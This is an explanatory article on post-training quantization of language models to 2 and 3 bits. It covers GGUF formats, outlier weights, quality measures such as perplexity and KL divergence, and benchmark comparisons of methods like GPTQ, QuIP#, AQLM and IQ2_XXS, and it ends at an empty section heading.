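# Response quality of language models after post-training quantization to 2 and 3 bits

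## How weights are stored in 2 or 3 bits, and how answer quality is measured

Post-training quantization reduces the memory a trained language model needs by storing the numbers that make up the model in fewer bits, without further training. It is now a common way to run an open chat model (one that anyone can download) on a laptop or a single graphics card. Models are often stored at 8 or 4 bits per number. Two and 3 bits are the low end of what people use for chat, and it is much harder to say whether a model still answers as well with so few bits as it did at 16.

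A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying and adding with a fixed set of numbers called weights, or parameters, which the model learns during training. A model with 8 billion weights is essentially a file of 8 billion numbers. Counts for six open models in ngrok's *Quantization from the ground up* show that nearly all weights are close to zero. The few that are far larger make low-bit storage difficult.

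Developers mostly publish weights in one of two 16-bit formats. FP16 uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (the order of magnitude) and ten for the digits, which gives about three significant figures and a range of ±65,504. BF16, designed by Google, uses eight bits for the exponent and seven for the digits, which gives only two significant figures but a range wide enough that calculations in large models do not overflow. Every quantized version of a model is compared with the original model, which has the 16-bit weights.

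A weight stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion weights and is not especially big by current standards, takes 159.4 GB. Migdał points out in *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?* that Qwen3.6 27B takes 54.7 GB, while an RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, has 32 GB of memory. The widely used free program llama.cpp loads the whole file into memory, so anyone with less memory than that has to use a smaller model or store the same one in fewer bits. The smallest 2-bit file of Qwen3.6 27B takes 9.6 GB.

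### Rounding eight weights by hand

The simplest form of quantization is rounding. Two bits can distinguish four values, which the computer writes as the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3. Weights are small fractions, so the codes need a translation: a scale *s*, the distance between neighbouring permitted values, and an offset *m*, the value that code 0 stands for. For a block of weights and *b* bits, the recipe is:

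- scale: s = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)
- offset: m = smallest weight
- code: q = (w − m) / s, rounded to the nearest whole number
- restored weight: s × q + m

An invented group of eight weights, 0.03, −0.12, 0.22, −0.04, 0.09, −0.20, 0.14 and −0.01, runs from −0.20 to 0.22, a range of 0.42. Two bits give four codes, 0 to 3, so the scale is 0.42 / 3 = 0.14 and the permitted values are −0.20, −0.06, 0.08 and 0.22. The first weight, 0.03, is 0.23 above the offset of −0.20. Dividing 0.23 by 0.14 gives 1.64, which rounds to code 2. Code 2 is restored as 2 × 0.14 − 0.20 = 0.08, an error of 0.05. Three bits give eight codes, so the scale is 0.42 / 7 = 0.06 and the same weight is restored as 0.04, an error of 0.01.

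| Weight | 2-bit code | Restored | Off by | 3-bit code | Restored | Off by |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.03 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| −0.12 | 1 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.22 | 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 7 | 0.22 | 0 |
| −0.04 | 1 | −0.06 | 0.02 | 3 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.09 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
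| −0.01 | 1 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 3 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

At 2 bits, the weights −0.12, −0.04 and −0.01 all become −0.06, and their original values can't be recovered from the file. The average error is 0.031, which is nearly 30 percent of the average weight size of 0.106. At 3 bits, the average error is 0.011, or about 11 percent.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation for the variance of the error. If the error is equally likely to fall anywhere within half a step on either side, its variance is the square of the step divided by 12, and each additional bit cuts it to about a quarter. Going from 2 to 3 bits reduces the variance more, by a factor of 5.4, because the step shrinks from a third of the range to a seventh. In the invented block, the mean squared error falls by a factor of 8.5, but a difference like this can be expected with so few numbers. The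 same arithmetic explains why going from 3 bits to 2 loses far more accuracy than going from 8 to 7, although both save one bit.

In the example, the codes take 8 × 2 = 16 bits, but the file must also store the scale and the offset, which add another 32 bits at 16 bits each. The block therefore takes 48 bits, or 6 bits per weight, three times the nominal 2. Larger blocks spread this overhead over more weights, but they also tend to have a wider range, which makes the step and the errors larger. According to ngrok, blocks in practice usually hold 32 to 256 weights.

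### Format names and actual bits per weight

The format that llama.cpp calls Q2_K solves the overhead problem by quantizing the scales and offsets too. GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, has many such types, and in their names the number after the Q gives the nominal bits. One Q2_K unit holds 256 weights in 16 blocks of 16. Each block has its own scale and its own offset, but these are themselves only 4-bit codes, and two 16-bit numbers for the whole unit (one for all the scales, one for all the offsets) turn them back into real values. The sum, using the sizes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists in its code, is:

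- 256 weights at 2 bits: 512 bits
- 16 scales at 4 bits: 64 bits
- 16 offsets at 4 bits: 64 bits
- two 16-bit numbers: 32 bits

Q2_K uses 672 bits for 256 weights, or 2.625 bits per weight. A comment in an early version of the source code of ggml, the library underneath llama.cpp, mistakenly gives 2.5625, the result of counting only one of the two 16-bit numbers. The 3-bit counterpart, Q3_K, has no offsets and uses 6 bits for each scale, for a total of 3.4375 bits per weight. The IQ types have less overhead and take their codes from a codebook, a fixed list of permitted patterns. The most compact 2-bit type, IQ2_XXS, needs only 2.06 bits per weight.

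Whole files come out higher again, because llama.cpp by default does not treat all parts of a model alike. It stores some layers in more bits than the name indicates, and the suffixes S, M and L (small, medium, large) mark how many. A user can switch this mixing off, but there is a good reason for it: with a suitable mixture, as Qwen's *llama.cpp* explains in the documentation of Alibaba's Qwen models, the error drops a great deal for a slight increase in size. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, the documentation page llama.cpp's *quantize* lists these sizes among others:

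| Type | Bits in the name | Bits per weight in the file | Size (GiB) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IQ1_S | 1 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| IQ2_XXS | 2 | 2.38 | 2.23 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| IQ3_XXS | 3 | 3.25 | 3.04 |
| IQ3_M | 3 | 3.76 | 3.52 |
| Q3_K_M | 3 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| F16 | 16 | 16.00 | 14.96 |

A file of this model labeled "1-bit" holds 2 bits per weight, and one labeled "3-bit" can hold 4. The 2-bit Q2_K and the 3-bit IQ3_XXS differ by less than 0.1 bits per weight, while the two 2-bit types in the table differ by almost 0.8. Dividing the file size in bits by the number of weights is therefore a more reliable way to interpret a claim that a model "works at 2 bits" than going by the label.

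The gap between the bit count in a file's name and its actual bits per weight also varies with the model. *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026), a user's upload to Hugging Face of a model with about 2.8 trillion weights, is also a Q2_K file but averages 2.673 bits per weight. Plain Q2_K blocks make up 832 of its 865 GiB, so the higher-precision layers raise the average only slightly.

### A few very large weights

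If the 0.22 in the invented block were 2.20 instead, the range would be 2.40 and the 2-bit step 0.80, giving permitted values of −0.20, 0.60, 1.40 and 2.20. All seven other weights would round to −0.20, so the block would keep its one large weight exactly but lose every difference among the rest. Using 3 bits would be barely better, because the seven other weights would share only two values, −0.20 and 0.14.

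Such a weight is an outlier, and *Astro* (2026) identifies the way outliers stretch the range as a central difficulty for low-bit storage. If the tool instead cuts the range off at, say, 0.22, the ordinary weights keep their precision, but the outlier is restored at a tenth of its true value. More bits would make this trade-off less severe, but 2 bits allow only four values. Small blocks limit the loss of precision to a few neighbouring weights, which is one reason Q2_K gives every 16 weights their own scale.

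A third way is to store the outliers separately from the block. *A Hardware-Aware, Per-Layer Methodology for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) puts any weight beyond roughly 2.7 times the block's standard deviation in a separate list, as an exact BF16 value with a 16-bit number for its position, and the remaining weights are quantized in the block. Each outlier takes 32 bits, but only about 0.3 percent of the weights cross the threshold, so the list adds around a tenth of a bit per weight. *Quantization of Large Models with Weight Outliers and Sparsity* (Tsigkounakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a separate sparse matrix for rows with outliers.

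Some large weights affect a model's output far more than others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's average score on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent, and it wrote gibberish. When they deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the critical one, the average fell by less than a point. Their explanation is that the critical weight, which sits in an early layer, multiplies an already large intermediate value into an enormous one. That value then passes unchanged through the later layers, where it lowers the probability of filler such as "the" and the comma. A quantization method that distorts this one weight can ruin a model even if it stores all the others accurately. Yu and colleagues found at most six such weights in any model they examined, few enough to keep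 at full precision.

Not every model seems to depend on its large weights in this way. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) rose by orders of magnitude in each. In five other models they deleted weights chosen for their size and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because the earlier work had already found that the critical weight need not be the largest, so choosing weights by size may have missed it.

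### What post-training quantization leaves alone

Plain rounding uses only the weights themselves. More refined post-training methods also run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find which weights matter most, then quantize so that the error falls where it does the least harm. This does not train the model further. In llama.cpp, the calibration results are stored in a file called the importance matrix, which the documentation highly recommends using.

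In quantization-aware training, the developer trains the model further while rounding its weights, so that it learns to work with rounded weights. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) describes a staged version that lets the model settle at 8 bits, then at 4 and finally at 2, because training directly at very low precision tends to make the model's error jump. This requires training hardware and data that people who download a model rarely have. Because a model trained this way has learned to work with 2-bit weights, its good results are weak evidence of how well an ordinary model will perform after a user compresses it to the same size.

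Besides its weights, a running model keeps activations in memory, which are the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next. Some of these are stored in the context cache (often "KV cache") so the model doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for every new token. The cache grows as the conversation gets longer. Activations and the cache can also be quantized, each with errors of its own, and activations are harder to quantize because their outliers are more extreme. Kurt notes that findings about reasoning can depend on whether a study quantized the weights, the activations or the cache.

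The GGUF types apply only to the weights. The program unpacks the 2-bit codes as it needs them and does the arithmetic at higher precision, usually 16 bits, although some of its routines briefly round activations to 8 bits. A 2-bit file therefore saves memory but does not necessarily run faster, as Migdał observed on his own laptop. It also leaves the context cache the same size. Migdał puts the memory requirement for the 9.6 GB file of Qwen3.6 27B at just under 18 GB, so the file size is a lower bound on the memory needed and sometimes a poor estimate of it.

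### Measures of answer quality

Users care about how quantization changes a model's output, not about the rounding error in its weights, which is easy to compute. Testers have six common ways to measure the change in output. The first uses the model's probabilities, which users don't see, and the last asks people what they think of the text.

**Perplexity** measures how badly a model predicts a given text, so lower is better. The tester feeds in a reference text, very often Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 collection, and records the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token at each position. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p. ngrok gives two examples with Qwen3.5 9B. After "The answer to 2 + 2 is", the model gives "4" a probability of 92.29 percent, for a perplexity of 1.08. After "And then I", it gives "was" 3 percent, for a perplexity of 33.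 The perplexity over both positions is 6.0, roughly as if the model had been choosing among six equally likely tokens. Only the probability of the correct token enters the formula, so perplexity does not change when probabilities shift among the other tokens.

**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** compares the quantized model's predictions with the original's. At each position in a text, the tester adds up p × ln(p/q) over every possible token, where p is the probability the original gives the token and q is the probability the quantized model gives it, and then averages these sums over the text. Suppose the original gives three tokens 90, 6 and 4 percent, and the quantized model gives them 90, 2 and 8. If the first token is the correct one, perplexity is the same for both models, but the KL divergence is 0.06 × ln 3 + 0.04 × ln 0.5, or about 0.038. It would be zero only if the two distributions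 were identical.

KL divergence has no upper limit and no intuitive meaning, and it can be compared only between versions of the same model on the same text. For *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, localbench uses about 250,000 tokens of code, chat, tool calls, science questions, non-Latin scripts and long documents. It warns that its values are higher than those from short Wikipedia passages, which are easier for a quantized model. KL divergence also does not show whether the probabilities moved between two synonyms or between a right and a wrong date.

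**Top-token agreement** is the share of positions at which the original and quantized models rank the same token first. At temperature 0, where a model always takes its most likely token, 85 percent agreement means that the quantized model would choose the same next token in 85 of 100 places. Even when agreement is high, the two models can write very different answers. If disagreements fell at random, 99 percent agreement would leave only about one in twenty 300-token answers identical. The measure doesn't capture how a disagreement affects the rest of an answer, because the tester scores both models on the same fixed text and the quantized model never has to continue from its own mistake.

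**Benchmark accuracy** is the share of questions in a standard test that the model answers correctly. To compare models of different strength, testers often report retention, the quantized model's score as a percentage of the original's. A fall from 80 to 60 percent correct is a retention of 75 percent. Guessing on four-choice questions scores 25 percent, so a model that drops from 65 percent to guessing still shows a retention of 38 percent. Accuracy also depends on how the test is given. In some multiple-choice tests the model writes nothing, and the tester takes the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer.

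Chance affects test scores more than the decimals in published tables suggest. On the science test GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, a score near two thirds has a standard error of more than three percentage points. An unchanged score can also hide flips, which are questions that the original model got right and the quantized model gets wrong, or the reverse. Ten flips in each direction leave the score the same. Accuracy also does not measure qualities the questions do not test, such as whether an answer is clear, complete and free of repetition.

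**Model judges** are language models that compare or score the answers of other models, which makes it cheap to assess free text. Migdał had Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash compare pairs of drawings by differently quantized versions of one model, without knowing which version had made which drawing. Many such comparisons can be used to calculate a strength for each version on the Bradley–Terry scale. A version that stands Δ points above another wins a comparison between them with probability 1/(1 + e^−Δ), so a one-point lead means winning about 73 percent of the time. A judge can favor long or polished answers and miss errors that it would have made itself.

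**Human ratings** come closest to the user's experience. People score the answers or pick the better of two, ideally without knowing which model wrote them. Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the number of answers is usually small, and raters can miss rare breakdowns and fluent factual mistakes in fields they do not know.

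## Six 2-bit methods on one 11-billion-parameter model

Studies of compression methods rarely agree on which one is best, partly because each uses its own model and calibration text. *Bielik-Q2-Sharp* (Prejzner, 2026) compares six 2-bit methods on one model, with the same calibration text for all of them. The model, Bielik-11B-v2.3-Instruct, is a Polish chat model with about 11.2 billion weights. It takes 22 GB at 16 bits, and the smallest of Prejzner's versions takes 3.26 GB. Prejzner spent about $285 on rented GPUs. The baseline was a version that Bielik's developers had already published in IQ2_XXS, the most compact 2-bit type in llama.cpp.

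None of these versions simply rounds each weight to the nearest permitted value, because that ruins most models at 2 bits. *WaterSIC* (Lifar, Savkin and colleagues, 2026) lists results in which plain rounding to about 2.1 bits raised the perplexity of Qwen3 8B from 9.7 to about 20 billion, far worse than picking tokens at random. Better methods use four main techniques, and most combine two or three.

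### Making rounding errors cancel

A layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products, so only errors in the sum reach the rest of the model. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, therefore look for the rounded weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared difference between the layer's outputs before and after rounding. X holds the inputs that reach the layer when the calibration text runs through the model. This objective is quadratic, so its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H = 2XXᵀ, shows how an error in one weight interacts with errors in all the others. That is why people call GPTQ a second-order method. It works through the model a few layers at a time:

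1. Run the calibration text (128 web excerpts of 2,048 tokens each) and compute H from the layer's inputs.
2. Round one weight *w* in each row to its nearest permitted value ŵ.
3. Adjust all the weights in the row that are still unrounded by δ = −(w − ŵ) / [H⁻¹]qq × (column q of H⁻¹), where q is the position of the rounded weight. This is the change that best cancels the new error.
4. Repeat until every weight has its code, then feed the outputs of the rounded layers to the next ones.

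The first two weights of the invented block are 0.03 and −0.12, and the permitted values are −0.20, −0.06, 0.08 and 0.22. Suppose the two inputs each have a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Rounding 0.03 to 0.08 makes the first weight 0.05 too large, so GPTQ lowers the second by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, to −0.16. The second weight then rounds to −0.20 instead of −0.06. This is further from its original value, but the two errors now have opposite signs and mostly cancel, so the mean squared error of the output falls from 0.0109 to 0.0025.

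An older method, Optimal Brain Quantization, already worked this way but chose a separate order of weights for every row. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order does almost as well, which lets all rows share one inverse of H and makes the method fast enough for very large models. Compressing OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, took about four hours on one GPU. At 3 bits, its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 8.34 to 8.68, while plain rounding gave 7,300. At 2 bits, it was 9.58 with one scale for every 128 weights and 8.94 with one for every 32, though the extra scales bring the 32-weight version to about 2.6 bits per weight. Smaller models lost more, with OPT-6.7B's perplexity rising from 10.86 to 14.86 at 3 bits.

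### Protecting the weights with large inputs

Importance weighting takes less computation because it ignores correlations between inputs and considers only how large each weight's input usually is. llama.cpp does this with its importance matrix. *SignRoundV2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple variant that tries many scales for a block and keeps the one with the lowest average of ((w − ŵ) × a)², where *a* is the average input to the weight. The same error counts a hundred times as much on a weight whose average input is ten times as large.

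Suppose the weight 0.03 in the invented block has by far the largest input. Plain rounding restores it as 0.08. An offset of −0.22 and a scale of 0.13 would allow the values −0.22, −0.09, 0.04 and 0.17, so 0.03 would be off by only 0.01, but 0.22, previously exact, would be off by 0.05. Importance weighting can shift errors onto weights where they do little harm, but unlike GPTQ, it cannot make two errors cancel.

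### Rotating the weights

Rotation deals with outliers by using the identity WX = (WRᵀ)(RX), which holds for any rotation matrix R. Rotating both the weights and the inputs leaves the output unchanged, but the rotated weights may be easier to round. For example, rotating the pair 2.20 and 0.03 by 45 degrees gives (2.20 + 0.03)/√2 = 1.58 and (2.20 − 0.03)/√2 = 1.53, which removes the outlier.

A common rotation for long rows is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 times the same factor. QuIP# (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) uses such matrices. In a row of 4,096 weights the factor is 1/64, so an outlier of 2.20 adds or subtracts only 0.034 at each position. Randomly flipping some signs beforehand makes the weights unlikely to line up with a row of the matrix. SpinQuant (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead learns its rotations from calibration data, and ButterflyQuant learns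 one for each layer, built from many small turns. The software can build some rotations into the stored weights in advance, but must apply others every time the model runs.

Rotation does not always help. In *D²Quant*, Yan, Bao and colleagues (2026) added a random Hadamard rotation to GPTQ at 2 bits. This raised Qwen3 8B's average score on seven commonsense tests from 47.8 to 54.1 percent but lowered Llama 3 70B's from 49.5 to 39.5 percent.

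### Storing groups of weights together

Eight weights at 2 bits each take up 16 bits, which can represent 65,536 patterns. Rounding each weight separately places these patterns on a regular grid. Many of them have several extreme weights at once, which is rare in practice because most weights are close to zero. A codebook replaces the grid with 65,536 patterns that better match the actual weights. For each group of eight weights, the file stores only the index of the nearest pattern, which still takes 16 bits.

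QuIP# takes its patterns from the E8 lattice, the arrangement of points that gives the densest packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions. The lattice is so regular that the lookup table is only about 1 KB.

AQLM (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) learns its patterns from the model's own weights and stores each group as a sum of vectors from several codebooks. With two codebooks of 256 vectors, two 8-bit numbers select one of 65,536 sums, although the file holds only 512 vectors. Prejzner instead used one codebook of 65,536 vectors, with no sums. This setting often gives better results. On Llama 2 7B, Cheng and colleagues list an average of 61.9 percent over five tests for one large codebook and 57.6 percent for two small ones. However, the large codebook takes more space. At 16 bits per number, it fills 1 MiB, so one for each of Bielik's 350 weight matrices would add 0.37 GB,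 almost exactly the difference between the AQLM and QuIP# files.

QTIP uses a trellis, a rule that makes the values permitted for one weight depend on the codes of the weights before it. This works like a codebook for 256 weights at a time, but the codebook doesn't have to be stored. VPTQ clusters groups of weights into a learned codebook and encodes the remaining errors with a second one, which makes its file much larger. IQ2_XXS combines its fixed codebook with importance weighting.

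### QuIP# against IQ2_XXS

The tests come from the Open Polish LLM Leaderboard, which has 22 tasks, ten multiple-choice and twelve with written answers. According to *Bielik 11B v2.2 Instruct*, the model page of an earlier version, the tasks include sentiment analysis and text classification but do not test chat. The leaderboard normalizes each score as 100 × (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline), where the baseline differs by task.

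On this scale Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, give the following scores for the original model and for three files in llama.cpp formats:

| Version | Normalized score | Retention |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, 16 bits | 65.71 | 100% |
| IQ3_XXS | 64.89 | 99% |
| IQ2_XXS | 61.34 | 93% |
| IQ1_M | 52.09 | 79% |

The 3-bit file scores almost the same as the original, and the 2-bit file keeps about 93 percent of the original's score. Prejzner's QuIP# version scored 61.10, which is also 93 percent. Without normalization, QuIP# averaged 71.92 percent and IQ2_XXS 72.07. QuIP# scored higher on eleven tasks and IQ2_XXS on eight, and they tied on three. On Polish text that QuIP# had not used for calibration, perplexity rose from 3.39 to 3.74.

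The two versions differ more on individual tasks. QuIP# was 7.2 points ahead on a comprehension task and 5.2 ahead on answering questions from memory, while IQ2_XXS was 11.1 points ahead on detecting cyberbullying when the model wrote its answers. Prejzner concludes that QuIP# better preserves reasoning and IQ2_XXS better preserves sharp classification, but his results only partly fit this. On a sentiment task, IQ2_XXS led by 5.5 points when the model chose among options, but QuIP# led when the model wrote the answer. On the DYK task, QuIP# led with options and IQ2_XXS led with written answers. Each task tested the same ability in both formats, so the answer format seems to matter at least as much as the ability. QuIP# also scored higher on an emotional intelligence test, 47.1 against 43.5, with a stated margin of error of 2.1 points.

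Prejzner's figure of about 2.6 GB for the IQ2_XXS file, 0.66 GB smaller than QuIP#, is too low. At the format's 2.06 bits each, 11.2 billion weights take 2.9 GB, even before counting any layers that llama.cpp stores more precisely. The real difference is probably much smaller, so IQ2_XXS matched QuIP# with a file of roughly similar size.

### Six versions on the multiple-choice tasks

Only four of the six methods produced a model that Prejzner counts as a success. The bits per weight below are calculated from the file sizes, and the scores are averages over the ten multiple-choice tasks unless otherwise noted in the table.

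| Method | Rotation | Codebook | Size (GB) | Bits per weight | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| QuIP# | random | lattice | 3.26 | 2.3 | 78.1% |
| QTIP | random | trellis | 3.27 | 2.3 | 79.1% |
| AQLM | none | learned | 3.62 | 2.6 | 79.4% |
| VPTQ | none | learned, in two stages | 5.00 | 3.6 | 79.4% |
| SpinQuant with GPTQ | learned | none | – | – | 62.9% (one task) |
| ButterflyQuant with QuIP#'s codebook | learned | lattice | – | – | 41.7% |

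The four successful versions differ less in their averages than in their results on single tasks. They range from 45.7 to 52.4 percent on finding names in text and from 71.7 to 79.4 percent on cyberbullying. Each version comes first on two or three of the ten tasks.

Methods with good multiple-choice scores sometimes wrote poorly. AQLM handled one of four test prompts well, and its text sometimes drifted from Polish into English and Czech. QTIP produced stray tokens and mixed languages until Prejzner trained some of its remaining 16-bit numbers to make it imitate the original model. Even then, it wrote coherent text for only two of the four prompts. The trained version averaged 74.3 percent on the twelve written tasks, against 72.3 for IQ2_XXS, but the difference varied widely by task. QTIP was 37 points ahead on cyberbullying and 27 behind on a task that required finding answers in a passage.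 Prejzner's overall figure of 76.5 percent for QTIP combines written answers from the trained version with multiple-choice answers from the untrained one, and he warns that comparing it with 72.07 for IQ2_XXS is not fair.

### Two versions that could not write

The SpinQuant version produced incoherent text, which Prejzner attributes to the software that ran it. SpinQuant requires two additional rotations at every step, one in the context cache and one in the feed-forward part of each layer, and he found no public program that applies them. He argues that the omission affects all the options in a multiple-choice question equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. When the model generates text, however, each faulty token becomes part of the input for the next, and the output becomes incoherent within five to ten tokens.

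Missing rotations may explain the SpinQuant version's failure, but one of Prejzner's own checks is evidence against this. The model with rotated weights wrote perfect Polish before GPTQ rounded them to 2 bits. If missing rotations alone were to blame, that test should have failed too, unless it ran on software that did apply them. The rounding is at least as likely a cause, since GPTQ is weak at 2 bits even with rotation. Yan and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B compressed this way scored 23.1 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25 percent. It is also unclear whether the SpinQuant version kept its multiple-choice ability. The only score Prejzner reports for it is 62.9 percent on the DYK task, on which the four successful versions all scored above 85 percent.

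ButterflyQuant failed at both kinds of task. Asked about the capital of Poland, the model repeated the word "Polski" endlessly, and its multiple-choice accuracy was 41.7 percent. ButterflyQuant used the same codebook as QuIP#, which suggests that the fault lay in the learned rotation or its implementation, but Prejzner did not find the cause. He suspects that the rotation suits the architecture of Bielik badly, a model whose developers built it by duplicating layers of the smaller Mistral 7B. The run also required four bug fixes, one for an error that made part of the program fail silently. The two failures are therefore weak evidence against rotation in general, especially as QuIP# and QTIP also rotate the weights.

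### Is 79 percent an information limit?

Four quite different methods scored between 78.1 and 79.4 percent on multiple choice. Prejzner suggests that this is a ceiling for Bielik at extreme compression, probably set by the minimum number of bits needed to preserve what the tasks require. If so, a better algorithm would hardly improve the score without more bits or further training.

*Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) gives the standard definition of such a limit in information theory. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per value with which any code can keep the average error at or below D. If the weights follow a bell curve and the error is small, each additional bit cuts the lowest achievable squared error to a quarter. VPTQ uses 1.2 more bits per weight than QTIP, which lowers the smallest possible error by a factor of more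 than five, but it scored only 0.3 points higher. VPTQ probably wastes some of its bits on codebooks. Even so, if a shortage of bits were holding QTIP back, a file 50% larger should have done clearly better.

A simpler explanation is that the ten tasks are not sensitive enough to separate the versions. Prejzner gives no score for the original model on them. If it scored about 80 percent, the four methods agree because each lost very little, and Bielik's own ability limits their scores. The leaderboard scores support this explanation. Over all 22 tasks, the 3-bit file scored 3.6 points higher than the 2-bit file, so there was still quality to gain above 2 bits, but VPTQ's extra bits produced no visible gain on these ten tasks.

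It isn't clear whether IQ2_XXS belongs in the same band. It averaged 72.07 percent on all tasks and 72.3 on the written ones, which implies about 71.8 on multiple choice, more than six points below QuIP#. But Prejzner reports no lead for QuIP# larger than 7.2 points on any single task, and QuIP# trailed by about five points on two of the multiple-choice tasks. These figures cannot all be on the same scale, so he probably scored the tasks differently in the two comparisons.

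Lifar and colleagues calculate the smallest possible error in a layer's output, assuming random weights that follow a bell curve, and compare GPTQ's error with it. GPTQ uses the same spacing between permitted values for every input of a layer, but some inputs are largely predictable from the others, and errors in their weights are easy to cancel. Let v be the part of an input's variance that the inputs before it do not predict. With entropy coding, which gives frequent values shorter codes, GPTQ's error grows with the arithmetic mean of the v values, while the theoretical limit depends on their geometric mean. For two inputs with v = 1 and v = 0.01, the means are 0.505 and 0.1, so GPTQ needs about 1.2 more bits per weight (½ log₂(0.505/0.1)) for the same error. The gap can be arbitrarily large when the v values are more uneven.

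Their own method, WaterSIC, uses finer steps for the inputs that are hard to predict and coarser steps for the rest. In theory, at low error, it stays within 0.255 bits of the limit. Results for Qwen3 8B at about 2.1 bits show how much the method can still matter:

| Version of Qwen3 8B | MMLU |
|---|---:|
| Original, 16 bits | 73.0% |
| WaterSIC | 61.1% |
| GPTQ with entropy coding | 53.0% |
| GPTQ | 34.3% |
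| Plain rounding | 23.0% |

On this model and test, the choice of method changes the score by up to 38 points at the same number of bits. WaterSIC's advantage over the codebook methods is much smaller. On Llama 2 7B at 2 bits, it reached a perplexity of 6.12 on WikiText-2, against 6.19 for QuIP# and 6.64 for AQLM. It did worse on general web text, with 9.81 against 8.16 for QuIP# and 8.56 for AQLM, partly because Lifar and colleagues calibrated it only on Wikipedia. They also count its size as the theoretical length of the compressed codes, and have not measured how fast a computer can unpack them.

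Even a method that reached this limit would not show how well a 2-bit model can answer, because the calculation concerns squared errors in the output of a single layer. Nobody has used it to derive the minimum number of bits needed for a correct answer. Lifar and colleagues cite estimates that a weight needs from below 2 to slightly above 3 bits, and two studies of how much models memorize that arrive at 2.2 and 3.6 bits per weight. A limit for Bielik may exist, but four similar averages on ten tasks are not enough to locate it.

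### Have newer methods done better?

D²Quant, from February 2026, keeps simple rounding and corrects two of its side effects. Yan and colleagues found that rounding the attention weights, which let the model draw on earlier tokens, shifts the average of the values passed to the next step. They measure this shift on calibration text and correct for it. They also give one matrix in each layer an extra scale for each column, which they can merge into the preceding matrix without increasing the file size.

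At 2 bits, D²Quant averaged 57.2 percent on the seven commonsense tests with Qwen3 8B, compared with 54.1 for GPTQ with rotation and 68.3 for the original model. With Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 51.0 percent, compared with 69.1 for the original, and scored 28.9 percent on MMLU, barely above guessing. The extra scale accounts for nearly all of the gain on the commonsense tests.

Yan and colleagues don't compare D²Quant with any codebook method. Its MMLU score of 49.9 percent for Qwen3 8B is well below WaterSIC's 61.1 percent at a similar size. Baseline results also depend on who runs the tests. GPTQ at 2 bits gave Qwen3 8B a perplexity of 23.3 in Yan and colleagues' tests and 57.5 in the results that Lifar and colleagues list, so the method and number of bits don't fully determine the result.

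SignRoundV2, from Intel, tunes the rounding itself. Instead of always taking the nearest permitted value, it adjusts by gradient descent whether each weight goes up or down, and it starts from scales chosen by importance weighting. It also ignores the largest 0.1 percent of errors during tuning, because these can push the adjustments in a bad direction. Cheng and colleagues compare it with the codebook methods at 2 bits, using average accuracy on five tests:

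| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPU hours, Llama 2 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, 16 bits | 64.7 | 72.4 | 68.6 | 75.3 | – |
| AQLM, one codebook | 61.9 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 70.1 | 336 |
| QuIP# | 60.6 | 70.9 | – | – | 270 |
| SignRoundV2, best setting | 59.0 | 69.3 | 60.4 | 70.9 | 6 |
| GPTQ | 41.6 | 34.4 | – | – | – |

SignRoundV2 is far ahead of GPTQ, but it beats AQLM on only one of the four models, and by less than a point. The two codebook methods date from 2024, so the best 2-bit scores on these tests have hardly improved since then, though getting close to them now takes about one-fiftieth of the compute. SignRoundV2's size advantage is also smaller than the 2-bit figure suggests, because its best setting has a separate scale for every 64 weights. At 16 bits each, these scales would add a quarter of a bit per weight, which Cheng and colleagues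 don't count. Quantization-aware training, which takes more compute, did no better than AQLM in their comparison.

None of these researchers tested Bielik, so a newer method might still exceed 79 percent on its ten tasks. For other models, more bits have helped more reliably than newer algorithms. Across six tests, SignRoundV2 retained 90 percent of the original score for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B at an average of 2.5 bits per weight. At 3 bits, it retained 96 percent for Llama and 99 percent for Qwen3.

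## Multiple-choice answers and written answers at 2 and 3 bits

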